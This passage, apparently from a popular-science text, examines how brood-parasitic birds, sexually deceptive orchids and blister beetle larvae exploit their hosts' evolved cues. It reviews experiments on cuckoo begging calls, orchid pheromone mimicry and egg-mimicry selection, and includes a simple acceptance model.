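The cuckoo and the brood tie exactly because of the gape area chosen for the cuckoo. The real rule must also be different, because the warblers fed a blackbird no more often than one of their own chicks. But the sum shows why a perfect copy of a brood's calls might not be enough. At the brood's rate of 3.6 calls a second, the cuckoo would score only 5.6, about a quarter less than the brood. It has to call faster than the brood to make up for having only one mouth. The cues add together, as Tinbergen found, and here an exploiter's chick supplies the exaggerated one.

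In their 1998 paper, the researchers wrote that the cuckoo's calls mimic a brood, but in their 1999 paper they concluded that the cuckoo succeeds by "tuning into the sensory predispositions of its hosts" rather than by mimicking the brood's signals. Both descriptions could be partly right, since the calls sound like a brood's but come faster than those of any brood in the comparison.

### Why warbler chicks do not call as fast

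Fast calling brings in a lot of food, but a warbler chick that exhausts its parents or starves its siblings by exaggerating its need harms relatives that carry many of the same genes. A cuckoo chick's dishonest signals don't have this drawback because, as Dearborn and Lichtenstein (2002) point out, parasitic chicks are unrelated to the adults that feed them, and normally to any nestmates.

A cuckoo chick also gets all the food its calls bring in. If a warbler chick in a brood of four called fast enough to bring four extra meals an hour, and the parents divided them evenly, it would spend all the energy on the extra calling but get only one of the meals, and its siblings would get the other three. A chick competing with siblings may do better to stretch its neck higher than to call faster.

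Kilner and Davies (1999), in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, found that cuckoo chicks do not beg as hard as they can, even though they have no such restraints. The chicks begged more when they were hungrier, much as honest chicks would. A single cuckoo grew about as fast as a brood of four warblers, but more slowly than a blackbird chick of similar size. On one measure of need, cuckoos drew more food from their hosts than warbler broods did, but not on another, so the evidence for extra greed is mixed.

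The parents may set the limit on how much food a single chick gets. Feeding a warbler chick that is already full does not increase a parent's reproductive success, so selection has not favoured parents that respond to one chick with unlimited food. Parents do respond to four hungry chicks with four chicks' worth of food, and a parasite that sounds like a brood can trigger this existing response. Honeyguides, African parasites that kill the host's young, also receive as much food as a whole host brood, and their calls influence how much the parents bring.

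### False mouths and red mouths

The chick of the Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, an Asian species, also removes the host's eggs and young, and then has to attract enough food with a single gape. Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging*, describe how the chick makes up for this by displaying a patch of bare, gape-coloured skin on its wing when the host parents arrive with food. The parents then seem to face more than one open mouth.

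A Horsfield's hawk cuckoo chick has a patch at the bend of each wing that hosts can mistake for an open mouth. Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda (2005), in *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition by hosts*, report that the patch's vivid yellow closely matches the inside of the chick's own mouth. It need not match the mouths of the host's young. Hosts bring more food when they see more open mouths, which normally works well because a nest with more open mouths usually contains more chicks to feed.

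Biologists long suspected that the colour of the common cuckoo's gape also helps it exploit host parents, because it is redder than the mouths of the hosts' own chicks. Noble, Davies and colleagues tested this in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo* (1999) by reddening the mouths of robin, dunnock and reed warbler chicks. The parents gave the red-mouthed chicks no more food than untreated chicks in the same nest. Reddening the mouths of entire reed warbler broods made no difference either.

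That result may depend on the species and on the light in the nest. In nest boxes with an extra window, great tits gave chicks with reddened mouths about twice as much food as other chicks, but in ordinary, darker boxes the difference was not statistically significant. *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos* also argues that earlier experiments on gape colour took no account of how birds see. A dye that looks strikingly red to a person may look less striking to a bird. Still, Noble and colleagues tested three of the common cuckoo's main hosts, and their experiment does not support the idea that a redder mouth gets a chick more food.

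### Is a cuckoo chick a supernormal stimulus?

Whether a cuckoo chick is supernormal depends on whether it is compared with a single host chick or a whole brood. Reed warblers feed a cuckoo far more than one of their own chicks, so it is supernormal compared with a single chick. It calls at a higher rate than a whole brood, but gets only about as much food.

The experiments also give conflicting results on how widely supernormal begging signals work. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) cite Tomáš Grim and Marcel Honza's 2001 study among the evidence that parasitic chicks gain food through these signals. They also describe 2013 experiments in which Ros Gloag and Alex Kacelnik played the calls of the shiny cowbird, a South American parasite that grows up alongside its host's chicks. House wrens, which cowbirds parasitise, fed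 their young more often when they heard the calls, and so did great tits, a European species with no history of raising cowbirds.

The great tits' response is hard to explain as a product of past parasitism. It suggests that cowbird calls exploit a preference many songbirds have for other reasons, much as the giant dummy eggs exploited a preference that evolved without giant eggs. Li and Hauber's 2021 experiment with red-winged blackbirds, an American species, is consistent with this. The blackbirds made more feeding trips and delivered more food when they heard the calls of the common cuckoo than when they heard the calls of the brown-headed cowbird, the parasite they live with.

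Tian and colleagues expected a similar result from barn swallows in north-eastern China, where common cuckoos occasionally use them as hosts. They fixed a loudspeaker within 30 centimetres of nests with chicks 12 or 13 days old, and filmed the parents for an hour at a time. At each nest they began with an hour of silence, then played, in random order, the calls of swallow chicks, of cuckoos raised by oriental reed warblers, and, in 2023 only, of a cuckoo raised by swallows. Over three years they filmed 93 hours with silence and 90 hours with calls from warbler-raised cuckoos.

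The swallows did not feed their chicks more in response to either type of cuckoo call, and in most comparisons fed them less. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the calls had no effect.

| Playback | Compared with | Feeding by males | Feeding by females |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuckoos raised by warblers | Silence | Lower (p < 0.001) | Lower (p = 0.037) |
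| Cuckoos raised by warblers | Swallow chicks | Lower (p < 0.001) | Lower (p = 0.013) |
| Cuckoo raised by swallows | Silence | Lower (p < 0.001) | No clear difference |
| Cuckoo raised by swallows | Swallow chicks | Lower (p = 0.020) | No clear difference |

Both comparisons have possible confounds. The cuckoo calls were quieter than the swallow calls, by about 3.5 decibels for the warbler-raised cuckoos and 6.3 for the swallow-raised one, or less than half and less than a quarter of the sound power. If louder begging brings more food, this could explain why the parents fed less during the cuckoo calls than during the swallow calls. It cannot explain why they fed less than in silence, but the silent hour always came first, so the parents might have slowed down later for some other reason, such as disturbance. The statistical correction for playback order cannot entirely separate the effect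 of silence from the effect of coming first.

A further weakness of the treatment with a swallow-raised cuckoo is that the researchers played the same chick's calls at all 45 nests. They had recorded this chick with a mobile phone when it was about 20 days old. The other cuckoos were 12 days old, and their recordings came from ten nests. Any effect could therefore be due to that chick, its age or the recording.

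Swallow calls made no consistent difference to feeding compared with silence, so a loudspeaker may be a poor substitute for a begging chick at these nests. The parents could also still hear their own brood, which a real cuckoo would have removed. The experiment is better evidence that some hosts do not feed more in response to cuckoo calls than that the calls reduce feeding. Cuckoo chicks have survived to leave swallow nests in China.

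A parasitic chick's call can be supernormal only to hosts with a particular feeding rule. A cuckoo call that exploits the reed warbler's rule may have no effect on a species with a different one. Cowbird calls seem to work on a wider range of parents, but nobody has compared cuckoos and cowbirds across enough host species to say why.

### Chicks that match their hosts

Some parasitic chicks look and sound like the host's young. Vidua finches, a group of African parasites, lay in the nests of other finches, and their chicks grow up alongside the host's. According to *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, the Vidua chicks have the same colours and patterns inside their mouths as the host chicks.

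Earlier descriptions of this likeness relied on human eyes and ears. Jamie (2020), in *Multimodal mimicry of hosts in a radiation of parasitic finches*, points out that people are poor judges of how similar two chicks look to a bird, and that begging involves sound and posture as well as colour. Mimicking several features at once is a stricter standard than matching mouth markings alone, because a chick with perfect markings could still be revealed by its voice.

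Lotem's argument may help explain why Vidua finches need to mimic host chicks so accurately. Their foster parents see their own chicks beside the parasite's and can safely learn what their own look like. But sharing a nest is not enough to produce mimicry, because cowbird chicks also share nests with host chicks and rely on loud, unfamiliar begging. A parasite that uses many host species could not resemble all their chicks anyway.

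Where hosts reject parasitic chicks, the parasite's chicks can evolve to resemble the host's, even in species whose chicks end up alone in the nest. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* reports that fan-tailed gerygones in New Caledonia usually throw out shining bronze-cuckoo chicks within 24 hours of hatching. Chicks do not develop properly structured begging calls until three or four days old, so the parents probably rely on sight. Gerygone chicks have dense white down, and the New Caledonian cuckoo chicks have bristle-like down in many of the same places, with short white down around the eyes. Cuckoo chicks rarely have such bristles, and chicks of the Australian subspecies have none.

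Other bronze-cuckoos adjust their voices as they grow. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* (ten Cate, 2021) describes an experiment with Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, whose usual host is the superb fairy-wren. Newly hatched cuckoos called like fairy-wren chicks. When researchers moved some to buff-rumped thornbill nests, their calls became more variable and then came to match those of thornbill chicks in length and pitch range.

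These cuckoos had no thornbill chicks to copy. Ten Cate's explanation is that thornbills feed a chick more when it happens to sound like their own, so the cuckoo repeats the calls that bring food. Feeding would then guide the cuckoo towards the right call even if it never heard a thornbill chick. Learning would keep the variants that the host responds to, as selection does with cuckoo eggs, but within a few weeks instead of over generations.

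Common cuckoos may also adjust their begging calls to their host, but the evidence is weaker than for bronze-cuckoos. Madden and Davies (2006), in *A host-race difference in begging calls of nestling cuckoos*, found that cuckoos in dunnock nests produce longer, lower notes than those in reed warbler nests. By moving chicks between hosts, they showed that the difference comes from experience rather than fixed inheritance. But Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) had found no difference in note structure among cuckoos from the nests of four hosts, including these two.

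This kind of learning has limits. Great spotted cuckoos that were moved to another host varied the number of notes in their calls but did not come to sound more like the host's chicks. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* reports that young Levaillant's cuckoos sound like their main host, the brown babbler, but generally not like a secondary host, the blackcap babbler. Either the cuckoos cannot produce the blackcap babbler's calls, or blackcap babblers feed them whatever they sound like. In the second case, a closer likeness would bring no extra food, so nothing would favour it.

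### Exaggeration by an exploiter

Parasitic chicks thus face two problems, which often need different solutions. Where parents reject strange chicks, a parasitic chick has to resemble the host's young in whatever features the parents check. Once the parents accept it, it still has to get them to bring enough food. *Signal exploitation by parasitic young in birds* (Tanaka and Ueda, 2005) draws a related distinction between parasites that exploit signals the host's own chicks use and parasites that exploit other sensitivities of the parents.

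A single chick can combine likeness and exaggeration. A common cuckoo chick's notes resemble those of a warbler chick, but it repeats them about 19 times as fast as a lone warbler chick does. It looks little like a brood of warblers, yet it gets about as much food as the brood it replaced, so it has been under no selection to look more like a warbler.

A giant dummy egg and a cuckoo chick's rapid calls can both push a cue beyond its natural range, so exaggeration does not show that a proxy has failed without an exploiter. A single playback experiment would not distinguish the two cases.

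## How orchids imitate the scent of female insects

Many orchids exploit male insects that are looking for a mate. Their flowers offer no nectar, but they smell like a female of the insect's species, and a male that tries to copulate with one flower after another carries pollen between them. Biologists call this sexual deception, and *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)* reports that it has evolved in at least 22 orchid genera.

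For a male bee or wasp, the scent of a female is an evolved proxy for a mate. Females of each species release their own mixture of chemicals, called a sex pheromone, so a male that flies towards the right mixture usually finds a mate. Orchids exploit this proxy by imitating the female's scent. Orchids that attract more males tend to produce more seeds, and their offspring tend to inherit their scent.

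### From scent to pollen transfer

Scent alone can attract a male to the flower. Vereecken (2011) describes early experiments in which males kept approaching flowers hidden inside mesh or velvet. In his own group's tests, male bees tried to copulate with small plastic beads that carried a synthetic copy of the flower's scent.

Sight and touch matter more once the male is close. Paulus (2019), in *Speciation, pattern recognition and the maximization of pollination*, describes the sequence in *Ophrys*, a mainly Mediterranean genus of about 250 species. The male sees the flower's lip, an enlarged petal that in some species looks like an insect. The lip of the mirror orchid, *Ophrys speculum*, has a blue sheen like a female wasp's wings and reddish hairs like those on her body. After he lands, he may use the direction of the hairs to work out which end is the head. While he tries to copulate,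 packets of pollen called pollinia stick to his head or, in some species, to the tip of his abdomen. Their stalks take two or three minutes to dry and bend forwards, and only then can the pollen fertilise another flower.

Australia's tongue orchids require a more awkward movement from their pollinators. Phillips, van Kints and colleagues (2025), in *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry?*, studied *Cryptostylis ovata*, whose only pollinator is the orchid dupe wasp. The part that holds the pollen is underneath the flower's lip, so a male has to move to the underside and reverse into the flower until the tip of his abdomen touches it.

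Many males that approach an orchid don't try to copulate with it. Phillips and colleagues cite earlier observations of this wasp at a small patch of tongue orchids. A third of the wasps that landed tried to copulate with the first flower they visited, and about three-quarters of visitors then left the patch. Of those that went on to a second flower, 22% tried to copulate with it. At these rates, only five or six of every 100 wasps that landed would try to copulate with a second flower. The orchid's success rate is therefore much higher if an approach counts as the male's error than if only a copulation attempt does.

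### How chemists find the active compounds

An *Ophrys* flower can produce more than 100 volatile compounds, and most of them do not affect the male's behaviour. To find those that do, chemists use gas chromatography with a male's antenna as a detector. They inject a flower extract into a long, narrow tube, and a stream of helium carries the vapour through it. Compounds travel at different speeds and leave the tube one after another. Part of the gas goes to an ordinary detector, and the rest blows over the antenna, which is fixed between two electrodes. If the antenna's voltage changes as a compound arrives, the male can probably smell that compound. The chemists then identify it with a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into charged fragments and measures their masses.

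An antenna's response to a compound does not show that the compound attracts the male. In *Identification of (Z)-8-Heptadecene and n-Pentadecane as Electrophysiologically Active Compounds in Ophrys insectifera*, Bohman, Weinstein and colleagues (2020) identified two candidate attractants in the fly orchid. One triggered a response in six of ten recordings and the other in two. Females of one of the orchid's pollinating wasps also carry both compounds. But the researchers could not find males of that wasp, so they used antennae from a close relative. Both species were too scarce for field tests, so the study does not show whether either compound attracts wasps to the flower.

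Florian Schiestl and colleagues completed all the steps in 1999 with the early spider orchid, *Ophrys sphegodes*, and the solitary bee that pollinates it, *Andrena nigroaenea*. The male's antenna responded to compounds that the flower shares with the female bee. Bohman and colleagues count 14, while Paulus, who took part in the research, counts 16. In the field, males tried to copulate with a synthetic mixture of these compounds. Schiestl, Ayasse and colleagues give a fuller account of the recordings and behavioural tests in *Sex pheromone mimicry in the early spider orchid (Ophrys sphegodes)*.

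All these compounds are alkanes and alkenes, chains of carbon and hydrogen common in the waxy coatings of plants and insects. Unlike alkanes, alkenes have a double bond between two carbon atoms, and the position of that bond affects how the molecule smells to a bee. Because the compounds are common, the orchid's scent is distinctive mainly for which ones it contains and in what proportions.

Australian *Chiloglottis* orchids use a much simpler signal. In 2003 Schiestl and colleagues reported that one species attracts male wasps with a single compound, chiloglottone, which the female wasp also uses as her pheromone. Other *Chiloglottis* species that grow together each use one or two compounds from the same chemical family, according to *Three Chemically Distinct Floral Ecotypes in Drakaea livida*.

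A scent can be specific because it combines common compounds in an unusual mixture or because it contains a compound that few other organisms make. Wong, Pichersky and Peakall (2017), in *The Biosynthesis of Unusual Floral Volatiles and Blends Involved in Orchid Pollination*, suggest that such scents act as private channels, attracting one pollinator without affecting other insects. Many sexually deceptive orchids have only one pollinator species, which also helps keep the orchid species separate. Xu, Schluter and colleagues, in *Floral isolation is the main reproductive barrier*, tracked pollen among three closely related *Ophrys* species growing in the same area and found that differences in pollination did more than any other barrier to stop them interbreeding.

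The compounds that attract males from a distance may not be enough to make them copulate. Bohman and colleagues note that males tried to copulate with a dummy more than twice as often when researchers added certain aldehydes and esters to the mirror orchid's main attractants. For years, chemists also knew which compound brought wasps to the tongue orchid but not what made them mate with it.

### The tongue orchid's missing compounds

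An acid, (*S*)-2-(tetrahydrofuran-2-yl)acetic acid, attracts the wasps. To look for other compounds involved, Phillips and colleagues cut each of eight flowers into four parts and offered each part to wasps separately. The middle and tip of the lip drew about twice as many wasps as the base of the lip or the other petals, and only they drew copulation attempts. These two parts contained two alkenes, 8-tricosene and 8-pentacosene.

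The researchers then applied synthetic compounds to red 3D-printed plastic flowers and watched each flower for three minutes at a time. They recorded whether each wasp only approached, landed, or landed and tried to copulate.

| Compounds on the plastic flower | Trials | Wasps that only approached | Wasps that landed | Landed wasps that tried to copulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid alone | 12 | 21 | 1 | 0 |
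| Acid and alkenes, lower doses | 36 | 124 | 18 | 1 |
| Acid and alkenes, high dose | 18 | 45 | 33 | 9 |
| High dose of alkenes alone | 12 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Acid and aldehydes | 12 | 19 | 27 | 8 |
| Aldehydes alone | 12 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Plastic flowers with only solvent attracted no wasps in 12 trials. The acid seems to attract wasps from a distance, and something in the alkene samples makes them land and copulate. But the effective dose was about 4.5 milligrams, which Phillips and colleagues consider unnaturally high. The flower's alkenes also match the female's poorly. Her main alkene is 8-tricosene, and she carries only traces of alkenes with 25 carbon atoms, the group that includes 8-pentacosene.

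Phillips and colleagues therefore proposed that the alkenes are pro-pheromones, compounds that do little themselves but turn into active ones outside the body. Oxygen in the air can split an alkene at its double bond into two aldehydes. In 8-tricosene, which has 23 carbons, this bond comes after the eighth carbon, so splitting it gives octanal (eight carbons) and pentadecanal (15 carbons). Splitting 8-pentacosene gives octanal and heptadecanal (17 carbons).

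The researchers tested a mixture of these three aldehydes and the acid, with an aldehyde dose about a thousandth of the alkene dose they had used. On the same two days, they also ran 19 trials with the high-dose alkene mixture. The aldehyde mixture drew about 2.3 landings per trial, compared with 0.7 for the alkene mixture. This is good evidence that the aldehydes are active at very low doses.

The evidence that aldehydes make landed wasps more likely to copulate is weaker. Of the 27 wasps that landed in response to the aldehydes, eight tried to copulate, compared with two of 14 for the alkenes on the same days. But in an earlier test of the same alkene mixture, nine of 33 tried, almost the same share as for the aldehydes. The wasps' response to the alkene mixture varied significantly from day to day, so results from different days are hard to compare. The trials with the acid alone took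 place almost a year after the others.

It is also unclear whether the aldehydes come from the alkenes. Less than 0.1% of the alkenes on a plastic flower would have to split to produce as much aldehyde as the researchers applied in the aldehyde test, which fits the hypothesis. But the researchers made their synthetic alkenes from two aldehydes, pentadecanal and heptadecanal, and purified them to just over 97%. Traces of these starting materials could explain why a large dose of alkenes worked, even if none split in the air.

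The evidence from the flower is mixed. The parts that attract wasps contained small amounts of pentadecanal and traces of heptadecanal, but no octanal, which both alkenes should produce. Octanal is the most volatile of the three, so it may have evaporated before the analysis. The three female wasps examined carried traces of all three aldehydes. Other insects, including some parasitic wasps, are thought to produce aldehyde pheromones by this kind of oxidation, so the idea is plausible. To test it, Phillips and colleagues suggest comparing flowers of different ages, applying antioxidants to see whether the aldehydes disappear, and checking whether the orchid has genes for making them directly.

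If the hypothesis is right, the difference between the flower's alkenes and the female's may matter little to the male wasp, because he may respond only to the acid and to tiny amounts of aldehyde. A chemical comparison of all the compounds in both scents would still show an obvious mismatch. The likeness has to be judged by how the receiver perceives it, as with the colours of cuckoo eggs.

### When a different scent works better

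Even in the compounds that males respond to, a less exact copy can be more attractive. Nicolas Vereecken and Florian Schiestl (2008) compared the orchid *Ophrys exaltata* with its pollinator, the bee *Colletes cunicularius*, using samples from 15 populations in western Europe. The orchid attracts males with alkenes that female bees also produce, but in somewhat different proportions. Males responded more strongly to the orchid's scent than to the scent of females from their own population.

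This is more surprising than a preference for a giant egg, because the two scents seem to differ in the proportions of their compounds rather than in intensity, and in Ghirlanda and Enquist's review mainly changes in intensity strengthened responses. Males might prefer an unfamiliar scent because it helps them avoid mating with relatives. They might also have learned to avoid scents like those of local females that rejected them, which could shift their preference away from the local scent, as in peak shift. In either case, selection should favour orchids that smell similar but not identical to local females.

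The mirror orchid may benefit from producing a stronger scent than the female wasps it imitates. In *Pollinator attraction in a sexually deceptive orchid by means of unconventional chemicals*, Ayasse, Schiestl and colleagues (2003) found that a few compounds attract the male wasps, including trace amounts of 9-hydroxydecanoic acid. Susan Milius wrote in a news report on the study that the orchids make more of the attractants than female wasps do and that males prefer the stronger scent. On that evidence, the flower's scent is a supernormal stimulus that evolved through selection on the exploiter, the orchid.

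However, Paulus, who also worked on the 2003 study, describes choice tests in which males found the flowers and virgin female wasps about equally attractive. A living female may have other features that make up for her weaker scent. The two results suggest that the flower can at least compete with a female, but not that males always prefer it.

### Males that learn to avoid flowers

A male that has tried to copulate with a flower often avoids it afterwards. In experiments, Paulus and his colleagues put a potted *Ophrys* plant where about ten male long-horned bees were searching for females. Nearly all the males tried to copulate with its flowers, but within 15 to 30 minutes they stopped landing. Moving the plant did not bring them back, so they had not simply learned to avoid the spot. When the researchers replaced it with another plant of the same species, the males immediately began landing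 again.

Males in a nearby swarm responded strongly to the same plant, so its flowers had not run out of scent. The first males might instead have marked the flowers with a repellent scent. To test this, the researchers cut flowers in half lengthwise and offered the bees one half of each. When the bees stopped landing, the researchers swapped in the other halves, which no bee had touched. The males ignored these too but landed on half-flowers from a different plant, so they had apparently learned to recognise the individual plant.

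Males can tell flowers apart partly by sight. When researchers put flowers behind clear panes and surrounded them with the same scent, the males still distinguished between flowers from two different plants, but not between two flowers from the same plant.

*Functional Significance of Labellum Pattern Variation in a Sexually Deceptive Orchid* (Stejskal, Streinzer and colleagues, 2015) examines what bees might be looking at on *Ophrys heldreichii*, a species from Crete whose lip has a bright, complicated pattern. Among the 161 patterns analysed, those from the same plant were more alike than those from different plants. The researchers also filmed ten males at a flower. The males approached in less than a second, typically tried to copulate for about six seconds, and then hovered in front of the lip for about 25 seconds, mostly two to four centimetres away and facing the pattern.

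Male long-horned bees are scarce and fly for only a few weeks a year, so the researchers used honeybees to test whether a bee can learn the patterns. They rewarded the honeybees with sugar for landing on one pattern and punished them with bitter quinine for landing on others. Eight bees learned to distinguish patterns from different plants with more than 70% accuracy. Another eight, trained on patterns from a single plant, still did no better than chance after 140 decisions. This shows that a bee's eyes can pick up the differences between plants, but a male long-horned bee would have to learn the pattern from a single failed mating instead of repeated rewards and punishments.

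This learning can benefit the orchid, because a male that avoids every flower on one plant but still tries the next will carry pollen between them. Paulus notes that self-pollination produces very few seeds, so an orchid loses little when the male does not come back. If all the plants looked and smelled the same, a male that had learned to avoid one would avoid them all. Variation between plants makes it harder for him to recognise the next flower as another orchid, unlike variation between host birds' eggs, which helps the hosts recognise a cuckoo's egg.

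The variation protects the orchids only for a while. Paulus and his colleagues could revive the males' interest with a new plant two or three times at most, after which the males ignored the flowers. Selection also may not have produced the variation for this reason. Stejskal and colleagues cite an earlier finding that approaching males do not distinguish flowers with a pattern from flowers without one, provided the scent is present. If males ignore the pattern until they land, it might vary because nothing keeps it uniform. A stronger test would measure whether plants with rare patterns receive more pollen than plants with common ones.

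### Have the insects evolved in response?

Cuckoos and their hosts coevolve, meaning that each evolves in response to the other. There is good evidence that orchids have likewise evolved in response to insects. According to Paulus, *Ophrys* species that independently evolved to use the same bee also evolved the same mixture of scents. The insects can also affect a flower's position. Males of the wasp that pollinates the mirror orchid search for females just above the ground. When Paulus and Claudia Gack offered them flowers at heights of 5, 10 and 15 centimetres, the males preferred the lowest.

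It is much less clear that orchids have shaped the insects. Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008), in *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, found alkenes in 18 of 20 orchid species, most of which do not use sexual deception. They concluded that the ancestors of *Ophrys* already made alkenes, probably for their waxy coating, before male bees began trying to mate with the flowers. Bees were already using alkenes as pheromones, so the orchids only needed to make more of them and adjust the mixture.

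The four species that male bees mainly pollinate produced far more alkenes than the others. One lip of the early spider orchid contained about 380 nanograms, compared with less than 2 in the early purple orchid, which female bees pollinate. But two of the four belong to the same genus, *Serapias*, and may have inherited high alkene production from a common ancestor, so they shouldn't be counted as two independent cases.

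Orchids can affect how the insects evolve only if the deception reduces the males' reproductive success. A male loses time and energy at a flower, and sometimes sperm. Gaskett, Winnick and Herberstein reported in 2008 that tongue orchids often cause male wasps to ejaculate, and argued that selection could therefore favour males that avoid the flowers. However, Phillips and colleagues describe this as an extreme case, with only one other confirmed example among sexually deceptive plants, a South African orchid pollinated by a beetle.

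A wasp population that loses many matings to orchids may still suffer less than a cuckoo's hosts do, because female bees and wasps that never mate can produce sons from unfertilised eggs. Those sons may then pollinate more orchids.

The males' learning need not have evolved as a defence against orchids. Paulus points out that male sweat bees learn the individual scents of females that have rejected them and stop pursuing those females. A male that treats a flower as another unwilling female would avoid it in the same way, even if none of his ancestors had ever met an orchid. Male *Colletes* prefer unfamiliar scents, which is even harder to explain as a defence because it makes them easier to exploit.

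A male that responded less to the orchid's scent might also miss real females, which would usually be a worse mistake than visiting a flower. Selection can therefore favour a better likeness in the orchid without favouring much resistance in the insect. Researchers could test for resistance by comparing males from places with and without the orchid, raised under the same conditions. If males from orchid areas were better at telling flowers from females before they had met either, that would suggest evolution and not just learning. Until such evidence exists, sexual deception looks more like orchids adapting to insects than like an arms race between them.

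### Beetle larvae that smell of flowers

Some insects also exploit bees through scent. The larvae of many blister beetles cling to solitary bees to reach their nests, where they eat the bee's egg and the food stored for it. Larvae of the North American species *Meloe franciscanus* gather in clumps on plants and release a copy of a female bee's sex pheromone, which attracts males of one genus of bee. The larvae cling to a male and must then move to a female during mating, because only she will take them to a nest.

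Alam, Kessler and colleagues (2026), in *The floral illusion*, found that larvae of a European relative, *Meloe proscarabaeus*, smell of flowers instead. The larvae gather in bright orange clumps on grass and release 17 compounds common in floral scents, including linalool and several derivatives. Newly hatched larvae do not feed on plants, and adult beetles do not release the compounds, so the larvae presumably make the scent themselves. The researchers also identified two larval enzymes that, when produced in yeast, carried out key steps in turning linalool into the other compounds.

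Researchers let single bees walk into a Y-shaped tube and choose between an arm with the scent and an arm without it. A synthetic copy of the mixture attracted two species of solitary bee, as well as honeybees and bumblebees. In a meadow near a nesting site, the researchers put the larvae's natural floral compounds on one cotton swab and plain solvent on another. The scented swab attracted more *Andrena vaga*, a solitary bee that the beetle is reported to parasitise, while an extract of the larvae's heavier, waxy compounds had no significant effect. These tests show that the scent attracts bees, but the researchers did not measure how many larvae reach a nest because of it.

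The larvae do not seem to be imitating a sex pheromone, although some bees use linalool to attract mates. Alam and colleagues found none of the floral compounds in three of the solitary bee species they tested. The scent also attracted females, which a copy of a female's sex pheromone would not be expected to do. A female can carry the larvae straight to her nest, without their first having to move from a male to a female during mating.

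The larvae's imitation is much less specific than an orchid's, and it attracts some bees that are useless to them, such as honeybees and bumblebees, which remove the larvae from their nests. Alam and colleagues suggest that an unspecific scent may still help where suitable bees are hard to find, because a larva that attracts many kinds of bee has more chances of meeting the right one. The larvae are also attracted to the mixture, which may help them gather in clumps with a stronger scent. This attraction may also mean that their ancestors used real floral scents to find flowers where they could wait for bees.

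Bees may find it hard to evolve a defense against the orchids' mimicry. Willow and cherry blossoms release many of the same compounds in early spring, so a bee that stopped responding to those compounds would find less food.

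## What decides how precise an exploit becomes

An African cuckoo's egg is a much closer imitation than a blister beetle larva's floral scent, yet drongos throw out most of the cuckoo's eggs, while bees of several species approach the scent. A rough imitation can last for as long as receivers respond to it. Selection makes it more precise only if receivers treat slightly better versions differently from slightly worse ones, so that exploiters with the better versions leave more descendants.

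### What a closer likeness gains

Suppose a parasite's egg differs from a host's egg by a distance d, in units of what the host perceives, and the host accepts it with probability

a(d) = 1/(1 + exp(2(d − 2))).

A host that follows this rule accepts nearly all eggs close to its own, half of those at a distance of 2, and hardly any beyond 4. The table shows what a parasite gains from each step towards the host's egg. The last two columns give its breeding success after the step as a multiple of its success before, one for a parasite that uses only this host and the other for a parasite that lays half its eggs in the nests of another species, which accepts every egg.

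| Change in distance | Change in acceptance | Gain | Success multiplied by (this host only) | Success multiplied by (two hosts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 0.02 to 0.12 | 0.10 | 6.6 | 1.10 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.12 to 0.50 | 0.38 | 4.2 | 1.34 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.50 to 0.88 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| 1 to 0 | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 1.05 |

The two middle steps increase host acceptance the most. A small improvement helps a parasite little if its imitation is very poor or already excellent.

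However, the strength of selection for an improvement depends on relative success. If the parasite has no other host, a female at distance 3 leaves 6.6 times as many young as one at distance 4, so selection for likeness is strongest when the imitation is worst. But a population that gets only 2% of its eggs accepted may die out before a better egg appears. A parasite with a second host can survive with a very poor imitation, and the same improvement then raises its total success by only 10%. Very poor imitations should therefore last mainly where the exploiter does not depend on them. For both kinds of parasite, selection weakens as the likeness becomes good.

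If a host accepts every egg, a closer match does not improve a parasite egg's chance of acceptance, so selection for likeness disappears. This may be why cuckoos have not evolved blue eggs to match the dunnock's. Even such hosts usually clear broken shells and fallen leaves out of their nests. Hauber, Winnicki and colleagues (2021), in *The limits of egg recognition*, gave American robins progressively less egg-shaped objects to find the point at which the birds stop treating something as an egg. A parasite of an undiscriminating host still has to lay something the host treats as an egg.

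A parasite gains more from a close match when the host is stricter. If the host in the example accepted half the eggs at distance 1 instead of 2, reducing the distance from 1 to 0 would raise acceptance from 50% to 88%. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* describes a model in which hosts and parasites evolve together. The more the hosts learned from experience, the narrower the range of eggs they accepted and the more closely the parasites' eggs came to match. Larger clutches and more frequent parasitism also made the hosts stricter.

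A real host's response can also be flat near perfect likeness, as the curve is. According to *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, these warblers rejected most poor imitations but accepted every egg from another member of their own species. In that experiment, a cuckoo whose eggs already fell within the normal variation of warbler eggs would have gained nothing from a closer match.

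### When the curve is not smooth or symmetrical

The example assumes that a mismatch in any direction is equally bad for the parasite. But American robins reject eggs browner than their own far more often than bluer ones, and *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020) describes a similar bias in great reed warblers, chalk-browed mockingbirds and common redstarts. A parasite of such a host gains a lot from laying bluer eggs if its eggs are too brown, but little from correcting eggs that are already too blue. Selection can therefore leave the parasite's eggs much bluer than the host's.

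The example also assumes that every small improvement helps. Dixit and colleagues found that this may not be true for hosts like the zitting cisticola, whose eggs fall into distinct types. They simulated two host populations with the same total variation in egg appearance, one with eggs in two clusters and the other with eggs that varied continuously around a single average. Hosts rejected any egg that differed from their own by more than a fixed amount.

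As the researchers made hosts in the continuous population more tolerant, the hosts accepted steadily more parasitic eggs. In the clustered population, few eggs lay in the gap between the clusters, so the number accepted hardly rose until hosts were tolerant enough to accept eggs from the other cluster, and then it jumped.

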